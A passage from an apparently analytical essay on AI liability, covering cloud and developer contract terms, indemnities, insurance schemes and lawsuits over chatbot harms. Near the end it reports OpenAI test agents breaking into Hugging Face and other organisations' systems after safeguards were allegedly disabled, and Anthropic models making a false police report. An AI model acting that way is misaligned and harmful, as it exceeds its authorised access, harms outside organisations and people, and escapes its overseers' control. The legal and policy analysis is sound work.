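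These companies also offer indemnities, but mainly for intellectual property. If a customer publishes text from Amazon's own models and a novelist sues for copyright infringement, Amazon will defend the customer and pay any judgment, with no cap. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that Amazon extended this indemnity to its DevOps and security agents in August 2026. Amazon may therefore pay if one of these agents copies somebody's code, but the indemnity doesn't cover the deletion of a database.

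The table compares three sets of terms. The OpenAI column uses the version of May 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what a customer can recover | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Outsiders' claims the company covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
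| Outsiders' claims the customer covers for the company | Any claim over the customer's use of the service | Claims over the customer's data, or over uses that break certain Anthropic rules | Claims over the customer's data or applications, or over uses that break the agreement |
| Does the cap still apply after gross negligence? | Yes, unless the law forbids it | Yes, unless the law forbids it | No |

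Providers that resell other companies' models promise less for those models than for their own. AWS (2026), which resells models through its Bedrock service, classes them as "Third-Party Content" in service terms updated in May and leaves them off its list of indemnified services. Customers have to look to the model's seller for indemnity instead, and the seller's own licence may apply, as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains. The models that Google Cloud (2026) listed for indemnity in April were likewise all Google's own. OpenAI's output indemnity excludes content from third parties' products.

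The companies also restrict how customers may use AI. Amazon's AI services are not meant for critical systems whose failure could cause serious injury or property damage, and customers who use them in such systems accept the liability. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk uses to AI agents and changed its indemnification clause to include breaches involving them.

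### A $100 million loss under Amazon's terms

Suppose the travel agency runs its own agent on processors rented from Amazon, and the agent does $100 million of damage to a hotel chain. The agency has $30 million and paid Amazon $2 million over the past year. The table ignores legal costs and other creditors.

| Who the court orders to pay | Agency bears | Amazon bears | Hotel chain bears |
|---|---|---|---|
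| The agency | $30m | $0 | $70m |
| Amazon | $30m | $70m | $0 |
| Amazon, if the agency had $100m or more | $100m | $0 | $0 |

In the first case, the agency might try to recover some of the money from Amazon. It would have to show that Amazon had done something wrong, and even then it could get no more than $2 million.

In the other two cases, Amazon pays the hotel chain and then seeks reimbursement from the agency, which has agreed to cover any outsider's claim over its use of the service. The cap doesn't apply to that promise, so a customer that paid Amazon $2 million could owe Amazon $100 million, while Amazon could owe the customer at most $2 million.

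Making a cloud provider liable may therefore change little when its customers are rich, since they will reimburse it. Reimbursement does no harm if the customer controls the precaution that matters, such as requiring approval before an agent cancels a booking, but it weakens the provider's incentive to take its own precautions, such as checking identities and acting on complaints. American courts limit this effect somewhat, because they often refuse to apply an indemnity to a company's own negligence unless the contract clearly covers it. When customers are poor, the provider bears most of the loss, so it has reason to ask for proof of insurance or turn them away.

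Anthropic's terms would leave more of the loss with Anthropic. If the agency had used Claude and the hotel chain had successfully sued Anthropic, the agency would have to indemnify Anthropic only if the claim related to the agency's data or instructions, or to a use that broke Anthropic's rules. An employee who asks for forty rooms probably hasn't broken those rules. Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to the employee's request, but its position would be weaker than Amazon's. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the agency would probably have had to pay, because the customer's indemnity covered any application the customer had built.

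### Terms that encourage precautions

A deployer with an indemnity from the developer has less reason to be careful. Suppose a deployer faces a 1% chance of a $5 million copyright claim, and a filter would cut the chance to 0.4%. The filter annoys users, which costs the deployer $20,000 in lost business. Without an indemnity, the deployer keeps the filter on because it saves $30,000 in expected damages. With an unconditional indemnity, the deployer switches the filter off and saves $20,000 at the developer's expense. If the indemnity applies only while the filter is on, the deployer keeps it on.

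Developers and cloud providers write this condition into their terms. Amazon owes nothing if the customer interferes with the available filters or fails to turn them on. ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions* traces this wording to a version captured in October 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude customers who disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. Google's wording is similar in an undated copy among Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend users of its AI products against copyright claims if they kept its guardrails and filters on.

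Conditional indemnities could also work for harms other than copyright infringement. A developer could indemnify deployers for break-ins by its agents, provided that the deployers limited the agents' permissions and kept logs. At present, such conditions protect copyright owners far better than they protect break-in victims such as hotels, because deployers have no indemnity for break-ins to lose.

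Suspension rights are broader. Amazon can cut off a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity poses a security risk to any third party. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity and what they are doing, and can suspend them for breaking its usage policy without owing them compensation. A provider that acts on a hotel's complaint therefore has little to fear from its own customer, which removes one excuse for inaction. But these terms don't require the provider to act, and the hotel can't enforce them.

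Contracts can also stop a provider from inspecting its customers' content. Amazon promises not to access this content except where necessary to run its services or comply with the law, which further limits what it can detect on rented processors. On Bedrock, however, Amazon reserves the right to scan automatically for harmful content and for breaches of the model makers' rules.

Customers have weaker rights to check on the developer. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers could request once a year an independent auditor's report on its security controls. Such a report could help a deployer judge whether its data were safe, but not whether an agent tended to break into systems when it met an obstacle.

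### Terms that leave the risk with customers

OpenAI's November 2026 terms make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and for supervising them as closely as the task requires. Amazon makes customers "solely responsible" for payments that their agents make through its payment tool. A deployer can respond by setting spending limits or requiring approval, but it can't retrain the model and may not be able to tell whether it was tested well.

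When deployers can't tell the difference, Coase's argument fails, and a cap on the developer's liability substantially weakens its incentive to spend on safety. Suppose the cap equals the fees each deployer paid over the past year. If each paid $100,000 and lost $1 million because of a flaw, the developer would owe them at most a tenth of their losses. At that share, the developer in the four-option example would spend nothing on safety.

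The developer may still lose customers after an accident, and outsiders can still sue it directly. How much the cap matters depends on these pressures and on courts' willingness to enforce it.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

A contract's cap on liability can be far smaller than the customer's loss. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to the "single-digit millions". A cap of $5 million, for example, would limit CrowdStrike's payment to about 1% of the losses Delta claimed.

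Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, alleging that it had been grossly negligent and had changed Delta's computers without permission. A contractual cap on liability may not limit claims of these kinds. Delta said CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had first tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 the judge let the main claims go ahead. This meant CrowdStrike could not rely on the cap to end the case early, but the ruling did not decide whether it had been grossly negligent or how much it would owe.

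Passengers had never agreed to CrowdStrike's cap, and some sued the company directly. A federal judge in Texas ruled against them in June 2025 for a reason unrelated to the cap, holding that the law deregulating airlines barred their claims.

CrowdStrike improved its safety practices anyway after the outage. It began releasing this kind of update in stages, so that a fault would reach a few computers before it reached millions, and gave customers more control over when to install updates. Its shares had lost about a third of their value in roughly two weeks, a loss far larger than the damages Delta was demanding, so it had strong reasons to change whether or not the cap held. Perhaps it would have made these changes before the outage if its contracts had exposed it to more of its customers' losses, but one case isn't enough to tell.

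The gross negligence exception to liability caps gives AI developers and cloud providers a reason to avoid the most basic mistakes, such as releasing a model without testing it. It does little to encourage care beyond that, because a company that tests its model, but too little, may be merely negligent and keep its cap.

### Should contracts replace tort?

The policy writer Dean Ball would prefer to handle AI liability mainly through contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes how American judges and scholars in the mid-twentieth century expanded tort at the expense of contract, hoping that liability would start a "race to the top" on safety and that insurance would spread the cost. Ball considers the result a failure. He writes that malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the market, and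 a few plaintiffs won fortunes while most people with genuine injuries got nothing.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* instead proposes a contract that AI systems negotiate for each commercial use of an agent. A florist might get generous protection from the developer and a hospital much less, because mistakes in a hospital cost more. The contract could also provide compensation for third parties. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about testing and reliability so that customers could judge the risk.

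This would improve on a flat 12-month cap in some ways. A price that varied with the risk would give deployers a reason to choose safer uses, and offering to pay for failures would give developers a reason to prevent them. Ball thinks cloud providers already "routinely indemnify low-risk uses of their services". That may be true of private deals, but the published terms mostly do the opposite.

A reader commenting on the essay objected that third parties have signed no contract. What a third party would accept from a developer depends on what the third party could win in court without a contract, so tort law has to come first. The reader added that the developer can usually invest in safety while the third party can't, and that high legal costs hurt injured people at least as much as companies.

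Ball's provision for outsiders doesn't fully answer this. If the developer is immune from the hotel's claim, neither the developer nor the travel agency has reason to promise the hotel much, because every dollar promised makes their deal more expensive. A legislature would have to set the compensation, so the hotel's protection would come from statute rather than contract. Ball's case is much stronger for losses the deployer bears, as in the PocketOS accident, provided the deployer knows what it is buying.

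Ball also excludes catastrophes. He expects managers to ignore such extreme losses and suggests that collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, may be a long-term answer.

### How an insurer could make a developer safer

In the four-option example, a developer with $30 million chose plan A. Suppose the law requires it to buy $100 million of cover, and an insurer inspects its safety work and charges a premium equal to the expected harm. The premium is $5 million under plan A, $2 million under B, $500,000 under C and $400,000 under D. Plan C then has the lowest total cost, $2.5 million for the premium and the safety work together. Without the requirement, the developer wouldn't buy the policy, because following plan A uninsured costs it only $1.5 million on average.

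If the insurer can't tell which plan the developer follows, it has to charge the same premium for all of them. The developer then saves nothing by being careful, so it chooses A. Insurers often deal with this through a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays. But the developer chooses C only if it has more than about $67 million of its own at stake, and it has only $30 million. When a company can't pay for the harm it might cause, an insurer therefore needs inspections or detailed conditions.

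*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other tools insurers can use. They can coach customers, refuse to cover the worst of them, reject claims from customers who broke their policy's conditions, and lobby for stricter regulation. They can also pay for safety research. Suppose a $3 million project would save each of five developers $1 million in expected damages. No developer would fund it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $5 million.

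Insurers may do none of this, for several reasons:

- They need data, and Ball notes the lack of any good quantitative model of catastrophic AI risk.
- Losses may come all at once. If 1,000 deployers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all use the same model and fail together, it still expects to pay $10 million on average, but it has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.
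- Competition can punish strictness. A company may leave an insurer that demands expensive tests for one that only asks for a signed form.

The CrowdStrike outage was a mild example of many companies losing money at the same time. Parametrix, which analyses the risk of cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of that.

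Critics of regulation by insurance can point to cases, reported by Trout, in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Helping customers avoid liability this way would strengthen the existing incentive not to test.

### The case for a single AI insurer

Trout tries to work out when the good effects of insurance outweigh the bad. The first step is to ask what makes companies careless without insurance. The causes include being judgment-proof or overconfident, expecting a government bailout, and racing competitors. The second step is to ask whether insurers could and would correct the problem, which depends on the kind of risk, the customer, the insurer and the market.

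Insurance can do less to improve safety where customers already punish carelessness, for example by abandoning a chatbot that gives bad answers. Trout thinks it could help most with catastrophic accidents that are not product accidents, because market discipline is weak there and managers are most likely to misjudge the risk.

Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, fits this description well. Developers are racing for market share, and the founders of young companies tend to be optimists. Safety research benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. A disaster at one company would also damage the reputations of all the others, but each company considers only the damage to its own.

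Trout nevertheless concludes that ordinary insurance markets are unlikely to realise this potential. The law would have to require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that policies usually exclude. A broad requirement covering routine risks would do less good. Ideally the developers would all use one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers. A single insurer couldn't lose business to a more lenient rival, and it would keep the full benefit of its research. Trout would forbid developers to rely on a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its own parent, because the risk would stay within the company.

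The explanation of why competition is a problem is persuasive, but it is a theory supported by examples from other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI. A mutual insurer run by a few developers might also be lenient with its members. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

Trout finds that insurance works best when one party is liable regardless of fault and the others are exempt. If the developer were that party, the insurer would know whose behaviour to inspect. A cloud provider would then lose whatever reason liability gave it to check customers or keep logs, unless the insurer made these practices a condition of the developer's cover or a regulator required them.

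### What insurers exclude and sell

Most businesses have never bought a policy that mentions AI. Until recently, many could assume that their general liability policy would cover an accident involving AI, but that assumption is becoming less safe. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One version lets an insurer refuse claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower version excludes only harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors.

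Insurance exclusions can encourage care because a deployer without cover has to bear the loss itself, but only if it notices the exclusion and has enough assets to lose. A small travel agency with an exclusion is more likely to be unable to pay a judgment than to become more careful, and a hotel it harmed would then have no insurer to collect from.

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the deployer might have a claim. The insurer has to measure the system before selling such a policy, so the deployer gets an outside test that it might not otherwise have paid for. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting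 Company similarly combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

These policies are small compared with the harms that worry Trout. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

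The United States has run a compulsory insurance scheme for catastrophes since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to persuade private companies to build nuclear reactors. It pays for an accident in layers:

1. The operator must carry the most private insurance it can reasonably get, currently $500 million for a large site.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.
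3. Beyond that total, roughly $16 billion, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims.

If an accident is serious enough, the companies must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which the first layer of insurance easily covered.

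The second layer gives companies a reason to watch one another, because a company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate plants. The mutual that insures owners against damage to their own plants uses those ratings in setting premiums. This is close to what Trout wants for AI, although the mutual doesn't cover harm to outsiders.

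American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the early 2000s. Insurance's contribution is hard to isolate because federal regulators also tightened their rules after 1979, and the Act covers every commercial reactor, so there is no uninsured group for comparison. The improvement also began more than 20 years after the Act passed, so compulsory insurance was not enough by itself.

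The liability cap weakens the incentive to be careful. In a nuclear accident that caused $100 billion of harm, the companies would pay about 16%, and the plant's own operator far less than that. The operator would also lose a reactor worth billions of dollars, which gives it a strong reason to be careful regardless of the cap. An AI developer lacks that reason, because it would still have its model after the model caused a disaster.

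AI developers could share losses as nuclear reactor operators do, but there are few of them. More than ninety reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, while five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. The richest could afford it, and the prospect of paying it would give them reason to demand safety tests from their rivals. They might also use those tests to keep new competitors out.

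Under the Price-Anderson Act, suppliers pay little for reactor accidents. If a faulty valve causes an accident, the reactor owners' insurance also covers the valve's maker. A similar scheme for AI would probably protect cloud providers. This would reassure a provider deciding whether to serve a risky developer, but would give it no financial reason to supervise that developer.

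## Lawsuits over AI harm and what companies changed afterwards

Liability caps, indemnities and insurance matter only when somebody brings a claim. Since 2024, people have sued AI developers over suicides, medical advice, legal costs and break-ins, and one mother also sued a cloud provider. Most of the cases are recent, so the evidence is mainly complaints, early rulings and companies' own announcements.

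### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people chat with fictional characters generated by an AI model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

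Garcia claimed that the app was a defective product, that the defendants were negligent and failed to warn of its dangers, and that they deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. Some of the characters posed as therapists. Garcia also sued for wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that almost all the claims could proceed. Only the emotional distress claim failed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The court had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so it decided only whether her claims would be valid if she could prove those allegations.

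The defendants' broadest argument was that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case. The judge accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a language model's output is speech.

The defendants also argued that the app was a service, which would have ruled out product liability. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia's complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or filter out indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. A developer can fix all of these, so liability for them gives it a fairly clear idea of which precautions to take.

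Florida negligence law normally imposes a duty to prevent a suicide only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital. The court instead based the defendants' duty on the allegation that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk they could control.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't use the case to estimate what a similar death would cost them.

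### Google as a supplier

The claims against Google in the case are the closest a court has come to judging a cloud provider's liability for a customer's AI model. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA. Google declined to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left that November. In May 2023 Google Cloud began supplying their new company with processors and received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) in return. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

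Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of the app. AI Laws explains that the maker of a component can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and the combination is defective. The court relied on the allegation that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. It then treated the cloud service as evidence that Google had helped build that technology into the product, because Character.AI allegedly couldn't have existed without Google's processors.

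This second step is weak. The app also needed electricity to exist, and a processor doesn't affect whether a chatbot pretends to be human. The court itself cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker and still had not taken a substantial part in integrating them. A provider that supplied processors but no AI technology could reasonably argue that it had contributed nothing to the defect.

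Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the developer's wrongdoing. This requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the wrong; careless ignorance isn't enough. The court found it plausible that Google knew, because its staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which Garcia said the app was built. It found the assistance substantial because Google had allegedly adapted its services to the developer's needs.

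Few cloud providers have built an earlier version of their customer's model, so few would have that kind of knowledge. Tailored service is more common, since leading developers tend to buy computing power under large negotiated deals, often from companies that have also invested in them. If other courts followed this reasoning, those deals would carry more legal risk than renting the same chips on standard terms.

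Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson told reporters that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the disputed facts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later chatbot cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of the model he used. In November OpenAI denied responsibility, citing its testing record and saying that Adam had broken its terms of use. The argument about the terms of use is similar to the contributory negligence defence in the economic model.

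Many more cases followed, and most of those against OpenAI were at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days of October. Eight came from state attorneys general, four came from private individuals represented by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had already sued in June, and Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California, many of which the state's courts now handle in one coordinated proceeding.

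One of the new private cases is over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Plaintiffs in such cases may have a transcript, but they still have to prove that the conversation caused the death, which is harder when the person was already ill.

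The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. A developer can protect itself from that accusation either by making its products safer or by promising less. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states would have had less to cite against a company that had never made the pledge.

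The plaintiff in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026, is Nippon Life's American insurance company, which never used ChatGPT itself. It had settled a disability claim with a woman who later wanted to reopen it. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to drop her lawyer and helped her file dozens of baseless court documents, which the insurer then had to answer. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

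Nippon, the insurer, is a third party like the hotel, and its loss is purely financial, so negligence law may not cover it. That may be why Nippon chose other torts. Some of these depend on the defendant's intent, and OpenAI can argue that it knew nothing about the settlement. Nippon is also asking for punitive damages of 33 times its compensation, well above the ratio of about nine that the Supreme Court has suggested as a normal limit.

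### Lawsuits and safety changes

Character Technologies and OpenAI both announced safety measures soon after families sued. The table sets these measures beside other events that could explain them.

| Suit or ruling | Safety change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues, 22 October 2024 | Character Technologies announces stricter limits for minors and reminders that characters aren't real, and points to a recent pop-up with a suicide helpline, the same day | The company described months of earlier safety work; press coverage of the death |
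| Families in Texas sue Character Technologies, 9 December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls, 12 December | Texas's attorney general announces an investigation, 12 December |
| Garcia ruling, 21 May 2025; more families sue in September | Character Technologies announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s, 29 October | Federal Trade Commission inquiry in September; new Californian law and a US Senate bill in October |
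| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls and changes to crisis responses announced on 2 September; controls launched on 29 September | OpenAI said the work was already under way; state attorneys general, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| Seven more suits against OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to protect minors, January 2026 | OpenAI had announced the plan in September 2025 |
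| First suit over the Hugging Face break-in, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI reports tighter controls on testing, 26 August | The break-in itself and the publicity about it |

Some changes came before the lawsuits that might appear to explain them. OpenAI's new testing controls came a month before the first suit over the break-in, so that suit can't have caused them, although the expectation of being sued might have. The seven suits filed in November 2025 can't have prompted a plan that OpenAI announced in September. Character.AI stopped rating its app as suitable for 12-year-olds in about August 2024, two months before Garcia sued but several months after her son's death.

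A change that follows a lawsuit is harder to interpret. OpenAI could hardly have designed parental controls in the week after the Raines sued, so it had probably started earlier. The suit may have made the work more urgent or only brought forward the announcement.

Regulators also had leverage over OpenAI. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to the company about children's safety while California's was examining its plan to restructure. An objection to the restructuring could have cost OpenAI far more than one family's damages. After meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, California's attorney general said he was encouraged by the changes made since the Raines' suit, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) notes that a California bill described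 children's use of poorly protected companion chatbots as a "reckless social experiment".

The lawsuits contributed to these other causes. The Raines' complaint made their son's death widely known, and the attorneys general acted soon afterwards. So the suits may have improved safety by revealing what had happened, even if the prospect of paying damages changed little. That would fit Sharkey's argument about the information that litigation reveals. It would also mean that higher damages wouldn't necessarily improve safety, and that a rule encouraging confidential settlements could reduce it.

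There is also no unaffected group for comparison, because every large chatbot developer saw the same news. Meta is a rough substitute, because it didn't need a family's lawsuit to change its chatbots. In August 2025, it restricted what they could discuss with teenagers after Reuters published Meta's internal guidelines and a senator opened an inquiry.

Internal records from before and after a suit would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed when managers approved a feature and whether they had discussed legal risk. Plaintiffs can demand them during litigation, but a settlement usually keeps them private. The records still wouldn't show whether parental controls or age limits had protected anyone, since teenagers may lie about their age or move to another app.

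Developers made all the changes in the table. None of them affects how a cloud provider checks its customers.

### Taamneh, Cox and a cloud provider's exposure

Two Supreme Court rulings make it difficult to hold a cloud provider liable for what its customers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State group in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack. The group had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and the relatives alleged that the companies knew this and did too little about it.

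The court ruled unanimously for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires a defendant to take part consciously and culpably in someone else's wrongdoing, and the platforms had treated the group like any other user. The justices also found that such services have no general duty to cut off customers after learning that those customers are using the service illegally. The case concerned an anti-terrorism law, but the justices relied on general tort principles, and the Florida court applied the ruling to Google.

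*Cox v. Sony* (2026) was a copyright case against Cox, an internet provider. Over about two years, a music industry agent sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who seemed to be sharing pirated music, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Cox had a system of warnings, suspensions and terminations, but Sony thought Cox did too little. A jury awarded $1 billion, and an appeals court agreed that a company was liable if it supplied a service to people it knew were infringing.

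The Supreme Court reversed this in March 2026. A provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. All nine justices ruled for Cox, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson wrote separately, as Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026) notes.

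*Cox* also weakens the pressure on services to remove material under the notice-and-takedown system. A service that ignores a notice risks less than it did when knowing about infringement could make it liable, so it needs the safe harbour less. Services will probably remove less material by mistake and leave more infringing copies online.

A customer might rent processors and use them to attack the hotel. Under the reasoning in these cases, a provider that offers the same service to everyone would not be an accomplice, even if it ignored the hotel's complaints. It would face more legal risk if it advertised to criminals or knowingly adapted its service to help the attack. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that *Cox* may also affect generative AI services.

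A cloud provider can still be liable in three main ways. It may have contributed AI technology as a seller or component maker, as Google allegedly did. It may have a duty, by contract or statute, to do something about its customers. Or it may have been negligent itself, for example by leaving its own systems insecure. Lior told Axios that companies hosting models may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to harm. The hotel could make that argument about a complaint the provider ignored, but it would first have to persuade a court that the provider owed it a duty, which *Taamneh* makes harder.

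These rules give a provider little reason to supervise its customers. Checking identities or reviewing complaints can only increase what the provider knows, and a plaintiff must prove, among other things, that it knew. Working closely with a developer on technical matters could help a provider notice danger, but it also makes the service look tailored. A provider may therefore face the least legal risk if it rents out standard processors and asks few questions.

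### Developers' agents inside other organisations' systems

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was unusual because OpenAI was testing its own models and so couldn't blame a customer. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

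In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites were also affected, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Anthropic's models also took unintended actions on outside websites, including making a false report to the Philadelphia police.

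Hugging Face had the most obvious claim but preferred to negotiate. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, it asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Hugging Face's chief executive called OpenAI a good partner and spoke of "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reads his remarks as a hint that the company is too small to sue a leading developer. Victims that depend on the AI industry have an additional reason not to sue, which the economic model leaves out.

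The plaintiffs have instead been nonprofits and a state.

| Date | Plaintiff | Defendants | Main legal basis | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit | OpenAI | Unfair competition and California's hacking law | A court order against further unauthorised access |
| 12 November 2026 | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | A court order against the companies' development of frontier AI |
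| 16 November 2026 | State of California | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Court orders, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

None of these suits seeks damages for Hugging Face or its customers. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to the incident, which it must show in order to sue under California's unfair competition law. Under that law, a private plaintiff can sue over violations of other laws, such as the one on hacking, but can obtain court orders and restitution, not damages.

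#### The intent requirement

Hacking laws apply to people who break in on purpose. The federal statute covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. California's covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else to do so, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack Hugging Face.

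According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly accessed the systems. That would help LASST only if a court attributed an AI system's knowledge to the company. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. In support, it says that OpenAI disabled safeguards on the agents and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

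LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't establish what OpenAI knew, and it doesn't mention companies that only supply the computers AI systems run on.

The warning that OpenAI received on 27 June could matter a great deal. Staff who saw an alert and decided that the test could continue may have been careless, but misjudging an alert isn't the same as deliberately ignoring it. If a court did treat the alert as knowledge, a developer with no monitoring might have a better defence than one whose monitoring worked. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this problem, since a company that switched off its alarms to avoid learning of problems would still be liable. Negligence avoids it more completely, because a court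 can find that the company was careless not to monitor. But Hugging Face would then have to show a kind of loss that negligence law covers.

#### California's suit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant monitoring. California's case doesn't depend on the hacking law's intent requirement.

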